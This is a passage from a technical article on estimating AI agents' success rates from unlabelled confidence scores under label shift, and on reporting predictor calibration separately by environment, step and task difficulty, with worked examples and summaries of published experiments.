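The first fraction is proportional to how often successful runs get the score $s_i$, and the second to how often failed runs do. The bracket is therefore proportional to how often the score would occur if a share $\pi$ of runs succeeded.

A little algebra shows why repeated averaging finds the peak of this function. One round of EM is the same as

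$$\pi_{t+1}=\pi_t+\pi_t(1-\pi_t)\,\frac{\ell'(\pi_t)}{m}.$$

The guess moves in the direction that increases the likelihood and stops where the slope is zero. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) derives the method from the general theory of EM, in which no round can lower the likelihood. Because of the factor $\pi_t(1-\pi_t)$, a guess of exactly 0 or 1 never changes, so neither is a useful starting value.

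Alexandari and colleagues proved that EM can't get stuck on a local peak, which Saerens and colleagues had warned might happen. Each term of the sum is the logarithm of a linear function of $\pi$ and therefore concave, so the sum is also concave and any peak is the highest one. In *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, Tasche (2017) points out that with two outcomes it is more efficient to set the slope to zero and solve for the rate directly. He also notes that Peters and Coberly had studied this EM algorithm in 1976.

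EM can also be understood as finding the success rate that best reproduces the observed mix of scores. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), du Plessis and Sugiyama showed that EM minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the observed data and the data that rate would produce.

### The confusion-matrix method

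This method needs only a yes-or-no signal. Suppose the team flags every run that scores High. In A, it measures the true-positive rate $t$, the share of successful runs that it flags (0.60), and the false-positive rate $f$, the share of failed runs that it flags (0.10). Under label shift, both rates are the same in B. If a share $\pi$ of B's runs succeed, the share of runs flagged there is $q=\pi t+(1-\pi)f$, so

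$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{t-f}=\frac{0.20-0.10}{0.60-0.10}=0.20.$$

Tasche traces the formula back to at least the 1960s, and Saerens and colleagues treated it as the standard method to compare EM against. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) adapted it to modern classifiers with any number of outcomes. With more than two outcomes, the method inverts the confusion matrix, the table of predicted against actual outcomes, instead of dividing by $t-f$. Lipton and colleagues also proved that the estimate approaches the true value as both samples grow, and bounded its error.

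The predictor doesn't have to be calibrated, because the method uses only which runs the predictor flags. Halving every score and the cutoff would leave the estimate unchanged. Besides enough data, the method needs label shift to hold, source runs that include both successes and failures, and a predictor that flags successes and failures at different rates. If those rates are equal ($t=f$), the flagged share is the same whatever the success rate.

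EM has a similar requirement. Garg, Wu and colleagues proved in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) that EM finds the right rate in large samples if the predictor is calibrated in the source environment and the confusion matrix built from its scores is invertible. With two outcomes, a calibrated predictor's confusion matrix is invertible unless the predictor gives every run the same score.

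Both methods include a test for whether the success rate has changed. Lipton and colleagues compare the distribution of predictions in the two environments, since under label shift it changes only if the success rate does. Saerens and colleagues compare the likelihood at the old rate with the likelihood at EM's estimate, and advise correcting the scores only when the difference is significant. In B, 20 unlabelled runs would typically give a test statistic of about 11, well above the 6.6 needed for significance at the 1% level. However, the test assumes label shift. A harder mix of tasks also changes the scores and would give a significant result, even if the original scores were still correct.

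### How many unlabelled runs replace a labelled one

The standard error of a share $q$ measured on $m$ runs is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/m}$. The confusion-matrix method subtracts a constant from that share and divides by $t-f$, so its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{t-f}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{m}}.$$

For comparison, checking the outcomes of $n$ runs gives a standard error of $\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)/n}$. In B, $q$ and $\pi$ are both 0.20, so the only difference is the division by 0.5. This doubles the standard error, so matching the precision of labelled runs takes four times as many unlabelled ones, for example about 200 instead of 50.

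EM does slightly better because it also uses the difference between Mid and Low. For EM, an unlabelled run is worth a fraction of a labelled one. This fraction is the resolution of the corrected scores divided by $\pi(1-\pi)$, both of which are parts of the Brier score. In B it is 0.0448/0.16 = 0.28, so about 180 unlabelled runs match 50 labelled ones. It is also the share of the remaining error that each round removes as EM nears convergence.

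Weaker predictors need far more runs. The table shows this for the confusion-matrix method at a success rate of 0.20. It assumes that the scores of successes and failures are normally distributed with equal spread, and that the cutoff is halfway between the two averages.

| AUROC | Unlabelled runs per labelled run | Unlabelled runs to match 50 labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7 | 360 |
| 0.70 | 18 | 900 |
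| 0.60 | 77 | 3,800 |
| 0.55 | 310 | 16,000 |

EM would still need about 200 unlabelled runs per labelled run at an AUROC of 0.55. It would also converge slowly, with each round removing only about 0.5% of the remaining error. In one experiment by Saerens and colleagues, EM needed at most five rounds. Here, a program that started at 0.80 and stopped once the estimate changed by less than 0.001 would stop at about 0.33, although the true rate is 0.20. Solving for the peak directly avoids the slow convergence.

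These figures also assume that the team knows the two error rates exactly. Suppose it measured them on 1,000 labelled runs in A, of which only 200 failed. The false-positive rate then has a standard error of 0.021, which alone gives the estimate for B a standard error of about 0.035, even with unlimited unlabelled runs. Checking the outcomes of about 130 runs in B would give an equally precise estimate. The false-positive rate is hard to measure when most runs in the source environment succeed, because there are few failures to measure it on. Lipton and colleagues' error bound also depends on sample size, with one term for the source sample and another for the target sample. Both terms grow as the predictor gets worse at telling outcomes apart.

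With an AUROC of 0.55, sampling error in the source environment makes the estimate useless. The true-positive and false-positive rates would differ by only 0.07, so an error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate would move the estimate by 11 points. With 200 failures in the source, the false-positive rate would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, enough to move the estimate by 40 points.

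Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' confidence in their own work is often this weak a predictor of success, so a team that has only confidence scores should spend its time checking outcomes.

### Why EM needs calibrated source scores

EM treats each score as a true probability in the source environment. Garg and colleagues illustrate what goes wrong when the scores are not true probabilities, using a predictor with only two scores. In terms of runs, suppose half the source runs succeed, and the predictor's yes-or-no guess is right for 80% of successes and 80% of failures. If the success rate falls to 20% in the target environment, the predictor guesses success for 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of runs.

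A calibrated predictor would assign 80% confidence to each guess, and EM would find the correct rate of 0.20. If the predictor assigns 90% confidence instead, EM converges to the rate that satisfies $0.9\pi+0.1(1-\pi)=0.32$, which is 0.275. If it assigns 70%, EM converges to 0.05. EM underestimates the change in the success rate when the predictor is overconfident in the source environment, and overestimates it when the predictor is underconfident there. The error is proportional to the true change, so a check in an environment with the same success rate as the source would miss it.

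The need for calibration has affected which method looked better in experiments. Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on data with equal numbers of two classes, then changed the proportions. On artificial data where the first class made up 10% of cases, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. They also tested the methods on three sets of medical records with a true share of 20%.

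| Records | EM | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% |

The comparison was probably unfair to the confusion-matrix method, because Saerens and colleagues measured its error rates on the same cases they had used to train the networks. Networks usually do better on those cases than on new ones, so the measured error rates would have been too low, which pushes the estimate towards 50%. Later studies measured the rates on held-out data.

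The confusion-matrix method then gained an advantage with larger neural networks, because their scores are often badly calibrated. Alexandari and colleagues tested whether EM would work well if the scores were calibrated first. They used a held-out part of the source data to compare several kinds of calibration, including temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw outputs by one number. With two outcomes, this applies a slope but no shift, so it can make scores less extreme but can't correct scores that are too high or too low on average. Bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds a constant for each class, which makes it the same as Platt scaling when there are two outcomes.

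The table shows the median mean squared error, times 1,000, in the estimated ratio of each class's target share to its source share. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the researchers changed the categories' shares drastically. In the eye scans, the share of healthy eyes rose from 73% to 90%. The regularized method is a version of the confusion-matrix method that pulls the estimate towards no change in the shares. The photograph results use 8,000 held-out and 8,000 target images, and the scan results use 1,500 held-out scans.

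| Data | Calibration | EM | Confusion matrix | Regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | none | 7.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Photographs | temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Photographs | bias-corrected | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| Eye scans | none | 56.7 | 25.6 | 23.5 |
| Eye scans | temperature scaling | 52.7 | 21.7 | 20.5 |
| Eye scans | bias-corrected | 10.4 | 14.2 | 22.5 |

Temperature scaling barely helped EM, but adding the constants made EM the best method in both cases. When the share of healthy eyes fell to 50% instead, however, calibration barely changed EM's error (0.197 without it and 0.195 with it, before multiplying by 1,000). On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the regularized method was slightly better than EM when the change was mild and the sample was large.

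According to Garg and colleagues, EM does better with well-calibrated scores because the confusion-matrix method discards information when it reduces each prediction to a few categories. When EM used scores calibrated only by the confusion matrix, the two methods performed about equally well. With finer calibration, EM's mean squared error was between a half and a tenth of the confusion-matrix method's, depending on the size of the shift.

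### Which source rate to enter

EM also needs the source rate $\pi_A$. Alexandari and colleagues recommend using the average calibrated score on held-out source data rather than the more obvious choice, the share of source runs that succeeded. They prove that, with enough data, any source rate other than that average makes EM estimate a change in the success rate even when the environment hasn't changed.

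The error can be very large. For example, a predictor fitted to balanced data and never recalibrated scores High, Mid and Low at 0.86, 0.50 and 0.14, and its scores average 0.61 in A. If the team entered A's true success rate of 0.80 and applied EM to more runs from A, the estimated rate would fall to zero.

Entering 0.61 as the source rate would prevent this, because EM would then stay at 0.61 in A. But the scores would still be too low, and the estimate in B would be about 0.01 instead of the correct 0.20. The team has to calibrate the scores. If it fits Platt scaling to random source runs before running EM, EM gives 0.20 in B. Platt scaling also makes the average score equal to the success rate on the runs used to fit it, so the team can enter either one as the source rate.

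### An incremental alternative from 2026

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes LEIP, a method that counts predicted outcomes instead of averaging scores. It could be applied to a success predictor.

1. Choose the runs with the most confident predictions, whether of success or failure. The size of this group comes from the confusion matrix. If the predictor correctly identifies 90% of successes but only 70% of failures in held-out source runs, the group is the most confident 70% of target runs.
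2. Label each of these runs with its predicted outcome. The share labelled as successes is the first estimate of the success rate.
3. Take the remaining runs one at a time, from most to least confident. Correct each score with the current estimate, label the run with the likelier outcome, and update the estimate.
4. Use the estimate from step 3 to correct the scores of all runs, and label every run again. The share labelled as successes is the final estimate.

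LEIP assumes that confident predictions are rarely wrong and so provide a good first estimate for the uncertain ones. Its scores can also be less exact than EM's, because it uses only which outcome is more likely after each correction.

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere tested LEIP on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The table gives the mean squared error, again multiplied by 1,000, for their most extreme changes in class shares. They used 2,500 held-out images for CIFAR-10 and 1,500 for MNIST.

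| Data | Calibration | Regularized confusion matrix | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | none | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Photographs | temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
| Photographs | bias-corrected | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| Digits | none | 2.62 | 2.99 | 3.14 |
| Digits | temperature scaling | 2.61 | 3.50 | 3.74 |
| Digits | bias-corrected | 2.60 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

With bias-corrected calibration, LEIP had a lower error than EM on both sets, though only slightly lower on the digits. Without this calibration, the regularized method was best, and LEIP was slightly worse than EM on the digits. The abstract's claim that LEIP consistently outperforms EM under different calibrations is therefore too strong. When calibration was poor, both EM and LEIP did better with source rates estimated by counting labels in the held-out data than by averaging the scores, the opposite of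 what Alexandari and colleagues found.

I doubt that LEIP suits success predictors. It assumes an accurate classifier that is confident about most cases, which is realistic for photographs and digits but not for agent runs. If the target's success rate were 0.10, even High runs would succeed only 40% of the time, so every run would be more likely to fail than succeed. LEIP would label them all as failures and estimate a success rate of zero, even if step 3 had produced the correct rate. EM would give 0.10, because it counts each High run as 0.4 of a success.

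Zhang, Batista and Kanhere also warn that correcting scores doesn't always improve a classifier. With extreme changes, accuracy rose slightly but average recall across categories fell by a significant margin. The invented example shows how correction can lower recall for a rare outcome. If a team in B counts any score above 0.5 as a prediction of success, correction raises its accuracy from 66% to 84% but reduces the share of successes it identifies from 90% to 60%. This would happen even with a perfect estimate of the success rate, because the cutoff is fixed at 0.5. A team that needs to identify more successes can lower the cutoff.

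### Wrong answers when label shift fails

In the example with a harder mix of tasks, the original scores of 0.9 for easy tasks and 0.2 for hard ones are still correct. EM starts at the source rate of 0.76. The first round averages the uncorrected scores and gets 0.34, which is the right answer. But EM then treats the lower average as a drop in the base rate and lowers each score to match. The next rounds give 0.15, 0.08 and 0.04, and the estimate continues down to zero.

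The confusion-matrix method does no better. If the team flags easy tasks, the true-positive rate in the source is 0.95 and the false-positive rate is 0.33. In the target, 20% of tasks are easy, so the estimated success rate is (0.20 − 0.33)/(0.95 − 0.33), or about −0.22.

Convincing failures cause the opposite error. In that example, 36% of runs score High, 38% Mid and 26% Low, while the true success rate is still 0.20. EM gives 0.61 and the confusion-matrix method gives 0.52. After correction with EM's estimate, High runs have a score of 0.905. A team with a threshold of 0.9 would accept all the High runs, and two thirds of them would be failures.

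### Warning signs in unlabelled scores

The easiest sign to spot is an estimate at or beyond 0 or 1. Let $R$ be a run's likelihood ratio, which is the odds implied by its score in the source, divided by the source's base-rate odds. Tasche shows that EM's estimate lies strictly between 0 and 1 if and only if the averages of $R$ and $1/R$ over the target runs are both above 1. With the harder mix of tasks, $R$ is 2.84 for easy tasks and 0.08 for hard ones, so its average is 0.2 × 2.84 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.63 and the estimate goes to zero. In B under label shift, the two averages are 1.58 and 3.33, so the estimate lies strictly between 0 and 1.

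Too little data can also produce a boundary estimate. With an AUROC of 0.55 and 1,000 unlabelled runs, the confusion-matrix method would give a negative estimate about 18% of the time when the true success rate is 0.20, even if label shift held perfectly. Tasche adds that poor measurements of the two error rates can produce impossible estimates.

A milder change can produce a wrong estimate that looks reasonable. If 60% of the target tasks were easy instead of 20%, the true success rate would be 0.62, but both methods would estimate 0.43.

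Comparing estimates from different cutoffs can reveal some of these errors. Tasche points out that under label shift, the confusion-matrix method should give the same rate, apart from chance variation, whichever runs the team flags. In the invented environments, the team could compare the estimate from flagging only High runs with the estimate from flagging both High and Mid runs.

| Target environment | True rate | EM | Flag High | Flag High and Mid | Mid share |
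|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, label shift | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Convincing failures | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Scores unrelated to outcomes | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

With convincing failures, the two cutoffs give estimates of 0.52 and 0.68. The last column shows why they disagree. In A, 30% of successes and 30% of failures score Mid, so under label shift 30% of all runs should score Mid whatever the success rate, and only chance could produce a share of 0.38. Chance would be a plausible explanation with 100 runs, but with 200 runs the share is about 2.5 standard errors too high.

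With more score levels, the team can run the same check by comparing the observed share of runs at each level with the share it would expect if its estimated success rate were right. Three levels allow one independent check, and each further level adds another. Two levels allow none, so in the easy-and-hard example the team could detect a problem only if the estimate fell at the boundary. Comparing the average corrected score with EM's estimate wouldn't reveal a problem either, because EM stops when the two are equal.

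The estimate in the last row of the table passes every check but is wrong. In that environment, 60% of runs succeed, but the overall mix of scores is the same as in B under label shift, so no analysis of unlabelled scores could tell the two environments apart.

A few labels are usually enough to catch an error this large. In the example with convincing failures, 4 successes in 20 verified runs would give a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.42, which excludes all three estimates. If the labels and the unlabelled estimate agree, the team can combine them. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) adds a prior to EM, which acts like extra runs with known outcomes, and also gives a version that updates with each new score. Real labelled runs can play the same role. With $k$ successes in $n$ labelled runs, each round of EM becomes

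$$\pi_{t+1}=\frac{k+\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i}{n+m}.$$

If the source scores were perfectly calibrated, 50 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled runs in B would together be about as informative as 330 labelled runs. But the team first has to check that the labelled and unlabelled runs give similar estimates. With convincing failures, 10 successes in 50 labelled runs would alone give the right rate of 0.20, but adding 1,000 unlabelled runs would raise the estimate to 0.56.

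The experiments testing these methods used images, medical records and artificial data, so their error figures may not apply to agent runs. Cao's audit used agent runs, but it corrected the scores with each agent's true success rate, so it didn't test whether that rate could be estimated from unlabelled scores. A direct test would be to hide the outcomes of a set of agent runs, estimate each agent's success rate from its scores, and compare the estimates with the true rates.

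## Reporting calibration separately by environment and difficulty

Suppose a team uses its agent in both A and B and calibrates one predictor on the pooled runs, 1,000 from each. The predictor's input doesn't include the environment, so each level gets a single score, the share of all runs at that level that succeed. At High, 600 of the 700 runs succeed, so the score is 0.86.

| Level | Score | Share that succeeded in A | Share that succeeded in B | Share that succeeded overall |
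|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Mid | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Low | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The ECE over all 2,000 runs is zero, but it is 0.19 in each environment. Every score is too low for A and too high for B, and the errors cancel because runs from both share the same bins.

The overall Brier score also hides the problem. It is 0.161, far better than the 0.250 from predicting 0.50 for every run. The score is also 0.161 within each environment, but predicting 0.80 for every run in A and 0.20 for every run in B does about as well, scoring 0.160 in each.

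The zero ECE also depends on the equal mix of runs from A and B. If a share $b$ of the runs comes from B, the overall ECE is $0.193 \times |2b-1|$. A team that later sent 90% of its work to B would have an ECE of 0.15, although neither environment had changed. Prior correction solves this if the team applies it to each environment separately, multiplying the odds by 4 in A and dividing them by 4 in B.

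Pooling agents, like pooling environments, can hide a larger gap for one agent. In Cao's audit, the corrected gap for predictions of success was 0.017 over all ten agents but 0.142 for GPT-5 mini.

### Pooling can also raise AUROC

The pooled scores above have an AUROC of 0.825, the same as in each environment, because they don't depend on which environment a run came from. After the team corrects them separately for each environment, A's scores become 0.96, 0.80 and 0.40, and B's become 0.60, 0.20 and 0.04. The AUROC within each environment stays at 0.825, but the AUROC over all 2,000 runs rises to 0.91.

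This happens because 68% of the pairs in the pooled AUROC compare runs from different environments. In nearly all of those pairs, the success comes from A and the failure from B, so a predictor can rank them correctly just by giving higher scores to runs in A. In the extreme case, a predictor that scores every run in A at 0.80 and every run in B at 0.20 has a pooled AUROC of 0.80. Its AUROC within each environment is 0.50 because all the scores tie. Its ECE is zero in A, in B and overall, so reporting ECE by environment wouldn't reveal that it can't distinguish successes from failures within an environment.

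Telling easy environments from hard ones helps a team decide where to use an agent, but it doesn't help a reviewer choose which 200 of 1,000 runs from environment B to read.

### Seven benchmarks in one pool

Zhang and colleagues pooled 3,446 runs from seven of their eight benchmarks, leaving out GAIA, to find out which of their 48 features mattered. A calibrator trained on the pool had an AUROC of 0.843 and an ECE of 0.033. Calibrators trained on one benchmark at a time, with the same 48 features and about 500 runs each, had AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.79 and ECEs from 0.06 to 0.12. Neither measure gives a fair comparison between the pooled and single-benchmark calibrators, although the pooled one seems much better on both.

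Differences between benchmarks could explain most of the advantage in AUROC. The success rates estimated earlier from the Brier scores range from about 10% on HLE to 92% on MATH500. At those rates, a predictor that knew only which benchmark a run came from would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.83. The researchers' results also support this explanation. A calibrator that used only five features, describing the number of steps and how much the agent wrote in each, reached 0.783 on the pool, higher than six of the seven single-benchmark calibrators reached with all 48 features. Run length probably helps to identify the benchmark, although it may also separate successes from failures within a benchmark.

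The low pooled ECE isn't evidence of better calibration, because ECE depends on sample size. Chance moves the success frequency in each bin away from its true value, which adds to ECE. This added error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so it should be about 2.6 times smaller in a pool seven times as large. The seven separate ECEs average 0.086, which is 2.6 times the pooled 0.033, though the close match may be partly luck. Sparser calibrators, which kept only the most useful features, also had ECEs as low as 0.031 on a single benchmark.

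The Brier score allows a fairer comparison because it averages over runs without binning them. The pooled calibrator scored 0.147, and the seven separate ones averaged 0.142. That difference is too small to show that the separate calibrators were better, but they scored no worse even though each learned from a seventh of the data. Zhang and colleagues could have settled the question by reporting the pooled calibrator's AUROC and mean score on each benchmark.

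### Early and late steps of a run

When a predictor gives a new score at every step, scores from different steps can also be pooled. Lin and colleagues propose a metric for this case, trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). It treats each scored step as a checkpoint, labels it with the final outcome of its run, sorts all checkpoints into bins by score, and computes ECE in the usual way. The rule for choosing checkpoints must not depend on the predictor, because otherwise a predictor that stops runs would also determine which data are used to evaluate it.

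Calibration errors at early and late steps can then cancel, just as those in A and B do. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend computing ECE separately for each step number and reporting the average and largest of these values alongside the pooled ECE.

They tested this on 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one document. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, and could take up to six steps. At each step it stated the probability that its final answer would be right, which gave 954 checkpoints. They also recalibrated these probabilities with isotonic regression, which maps scores to success frequencies without reversing their order. The last row of the table comes from a logistic regression whose only useful input was the step number.

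| Score | TC-ECE | Average ECE by step | Largest ECE at one step | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.125 | 0.196 | 0.289 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| Recalibrated on all steps together | 0.028 | 0.125 | 0.260 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| Step number only | 0.046 | 0.082 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.562 |

Recalibration cut the pooled error by more than three quarters, to 0.028, but barely reduced the largest error at a single step. A reader who saw only the pooled error would wrongly conclude that recalibration had solved the problem.

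Each single-step figure partly reflects chance, because few runs last beyond three steps. To measure this, Lin and colleagues simulated a predictor that was calibrated at every step, with the same numbers of checkpoints. For the stated probabilities, the largest single-step error was 2.3 times the pooled error, and the simulation often produced a ratio that high (p = 0.45). After recalibration, the ratio was 9.3, which chance would rarely produce (p = 0.001).

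A simpler measure, the mean score minus the success rate at each step, gave the clearest sign. It showed a large shift from underconfidence at early steps to overconfidence at late ones, which was barely visible in the ECE figures. A changing base rate probably explains much of this shift. Of the 201 runs that finished in exactly three steps, 77% succeeded, compared with only 13% of the 15 that reached the six-step limit. Most runs still going at step five are likely to fail, so a score that was about right at step two is too high by then.

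Lin and colleagues warn that these results don't describe current frontier agents. They also ran experiments with other models and with up to 50 steps, and concluded that pooling can hide late overconfidence.

### Attempts at the same task

A pool can also mix tasks of different difficulty within one environment. Hathidara uses three versions of AUROC to separate the effect of difficulty from the rest. Pooled AUROC compares any step of a successful run with any step of a failed one. Between-task AUROC first replaces each step's confidence with the average for its task, so only differences between tasks can raise it. Within-task AUROC compares only successful and failed attempts at the same task, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect it.

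The main test used 128 household tasks that the agents had not trained on, from a text-only environment called ALFWorld. The training rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for stating confidence close to the final outcome. The table covers the first three steps of each run and gives the range over four versions of the training.

| Comparison | 7B, untrained | 7B, trained | 14B, untrained |
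|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 | 0.722 |
| Between tasks | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 | 0.830 |
| Within a task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 | 0.456 |

Even before training, the agents ranked tasks well but could hardly tell successful attempts from failed ones on the same task. The 14B model had a respectable pooled AUROC of 0.722, but its within-task ranking was no better than chance (95% interval 0.395 to 0.519). Training raised the pooled AUROC for all four versions but produced no detectable gain within tasks. The within-task figures are imprecise because only 15 to 22 tasks in each column had both a success and a failure.

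Position in the run also inflates pooled AUROC, because successful runs end sooner and late steps come mostly from failures. Over all steps, ranking steps only by how early they occurred gave an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.740 for the untrained 7B agent's confidence. When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task and the same step number, the agent's confidence had an AUROC of 0.633.

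The calibration results are a good reason to also report a constant predictor's score. Training reduced ECE over all steps from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. But only about 5% of steps came from successful runs, so a constant prediction would have had a Brier score in the same range. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement came from the agent learning the base rate. The success rate was 20% when counted by run, because failed runs contribute more steps. A report therefore has to state whether it counts runs or steps.

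The other two environments add little evidence. In TextWorld, a collection of text adventure games, within-task AUROC over the first three steps improved by 0.070 on tasks where the comparison was possible. Over all tasks with both successes and failures, it was only 0.506 after training. Hathidara also couldn't separate the effect of the calibration reward from that of learning the answer format. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent succeeded in less than 2% of runs. Only two or three tasks had both successes and failures, so Hathidara reports no usable within-task figure, although the pooled AUROC was 0.825 before training.

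Between-task ranking is enough for a team choosing which tasks to give an agent. The team needs the within-task figure if it also wants to choose the best of, say, five attempts at one task, because only within-task ranking helps with that choice. Measuring within-task ranking requires several attempts per task.

### How to define difficulty

The simplest grouping is by environment, since the team always knows which environment a task belongs to and success rates often differ greatly between environments. Within an environment, the team can group tasks by how long they take a skilled person. That time doesn't depend on any agent, so the groups stay the same when the agent improves. But it is expensive to measure, and a repetitive task that takes a person all day may be easy for an agent.

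Other agents' pass rates are usually a better guide to which tasks are hard for agents. On a public benchmark, they may be available without extra runs. In Cao's data, for example, all ten agents attempted the same tasks, so the pass rates of the other nine could be used to group tasks by difficulty for each agent. But these groups become outdated as agents improve and fewer tasks remain in the hard group.

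A team should never define difficulty by the outcomes of the runs it is scoring. Suppose it labeled A's failed runs hard and successful runs easy. A's original scores of 0.96, 0.80 and 0.40 are perfectly calibrated, but they average 0.58 among the failures and 0.86 among the successes. Since the success rates in those groups are 0 and 1 by definition, the predictor would look badly overconfident on hard runs and underconfident on easy ones.

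The mistake is less obvious when a team uses its own agent's pass rates. Imagine that every task has a true success probability of 0.5, that the predictor always gives 0.5, and that the agent attempts each task five times. By luck alone, some tasks will have at most one success. If the team labels these hard and then checks calibration on the same attempts, only 17% of the runs in the hard group will have succeeded, and the predictor will seem overconfident by 0.33. The team can avoid this by using some attempts to define the groups and others to check calibration.

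Run length causes the same problem, because a failing agent often keeps going until it reaches the limit. Lin and colleagues gave one baseline the total number of steps in each run. Its AUROC was 0.645, higher than that of the agent's stated probability, because the total partly reveals the outcome. Grouping by the number of steps taken so far avoids this problem.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, illustrate the general rule with a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain every day in one city and 20% in another, which matches how often it rains in each. The first city's mayor complains that the forecasts were too high on the days that turned out sunny. The complaint isn't evidence of a bad forecast, because nobody could have picked out those days in advance.

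### When a pooled figure is enough

Pooled calibration is reasonable if the team's future runs come from A and B in the same proportions as its test runs, because the pooled scores are then right on average. A team that accepts every High run at 0.86 correctly expects 14% of them to fail, which is enough to plan its budget for repairs.

*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) points out that ordinary calibration also guarantees only averages. People who rely on the agent in B would see 40% of the accepted runs fail, while those in A would see 4% fail. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stronger requirement, multicalibration, for cases like this. A predictor is multicalibrated for a list of groups if it is calibrated, within a small tolerance, in every group on the list. The groups can overlap, so one run can count as a coding task, a task that takes a person over an hour, and a run in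 B. Each group must be reasonably large, and membership must be computable from the information available to the predictor before the outcome.

Multicalibration protects against changes in the mix of environments. If 80% of tasks with a score of 0.8 succeed in A, and the same is true in B, then 80% will succeed in any combination of the two. This protection covers only the groups on the list, and it would not help if the team moved to a third environment or if an upgrade changed the agent's success rate within B.

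Separate calibration can improve decisions even when the mix never changes. At the earlier costs of \$5 for a review and \$50 for an uncaught failure, the threshold is 0.9. With the pooled scores, no run reaches 0.9, so the team reviews all 2,000 at a cost of \$10,000. With separately corrected scores, it can accept the 500 High runs in A, of which 20 fail. Reviewing the other 1,500 costs \$7,500 and the failures cost \$1,000, for a total of \$8,500.

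In principle, correcting each group separately need not reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show how to adjust any predictor until it is multicalibrated without making its squared error worse. In this example, separate correction lowers the Brier score from 0.161 to 0.115. In practice, it requires enough labelled runs in each group. A pooled figure is adequate for forecasting totals over a stable mix of runs, but a team that makes decisions about individual runs, or expects its mix to change, should check calibration within each group.

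### Small groups and many groups

An obvious objection is that splitting the data leaves too few runs in each group. This is a serious problem for ECE but a smaller one for the gap between mean score and success rate, which needs no bins. If $g$ is the gap in a group of $n$ runs, its 95% interval is approximately

$$g \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{Brier}-g^2}{n}},$$

where $\text{Brier}-g^2$ is the variance of the score minus the outcome. With 50 runs from B, the pooled scores would typically show a gap of 0.19, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.29. That is wide, but it excludes zero. If several runs share a task, the team should again resample whole tasks. For groups too small even for this, it should at least state how many runs they contain. Lin and colleagues computed ECE only for steps with at least 30 checkpoints, and warn that the late steps such a rule excludes are those most likely to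 be miscalibrated.

A group can have a gap of zero and still be poorly calibrated if its scores are too high in one range and too low in another. ECE can detect that, but it is biased upwards in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated predictor's scores fill ten bins evenly from 0 to 1, its measured ECE will be about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.10 for 100 runs and 0.03 for 1,000. A small group will therefore look worse than an equally well calibrated large one.

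The remedy is to simulate the ECE of a calibrated predictor. The team keeps the scores in a group, randomly marks each run as a success or failure using its score as the probability of success, and computes the ECE. Repeating this a thousand times shows which values are normal for those scores and that many runs. Only a measured ECE well above those values is evidence of miscalibration.

When there are many groups, some will look miscalibrated by luck. Among 40 groups that are all well calibrated, about two will have a 95% interval that excludes zero. The team can choose its groups before looking at outcomes and widen the intervals to allow for the number of comparisons. For 40 groups, a standard adjustment replaces the 1.96 in the formula with about 3.2, so keeping the original width takes about 2.7 times as many runs.

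The size of the smallest group is a tighter limit than the number of groups. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' simplest analysis, the number of labelled examples sufficient for multicalibration grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But it also grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest group's share of the data, so halving that share multiplies the number of examples by 64. They improve on this bound, and it describes a worst case, so it is unsuitable for planning a sample. Still, it suggests using a few large, overlapping groups rather than a separate group for every combination of environment, task type and difficulty level.

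### A filled-in report

The table shows the invented predictor's results twice, first with the pooled scores and then after a separate correction for each environment. A positive gap means overconfidence. The constant predictor uses each row's own success rate as its prediction.

| Scores | Environment | Runs | Success rate | Mean score | Gap (95% interval) | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score, constant | ECE |
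|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | A | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.61 | −0.19 (−0.21 to −0.17) | 0.825 | 0.161 | 0.160 | 0.19 |
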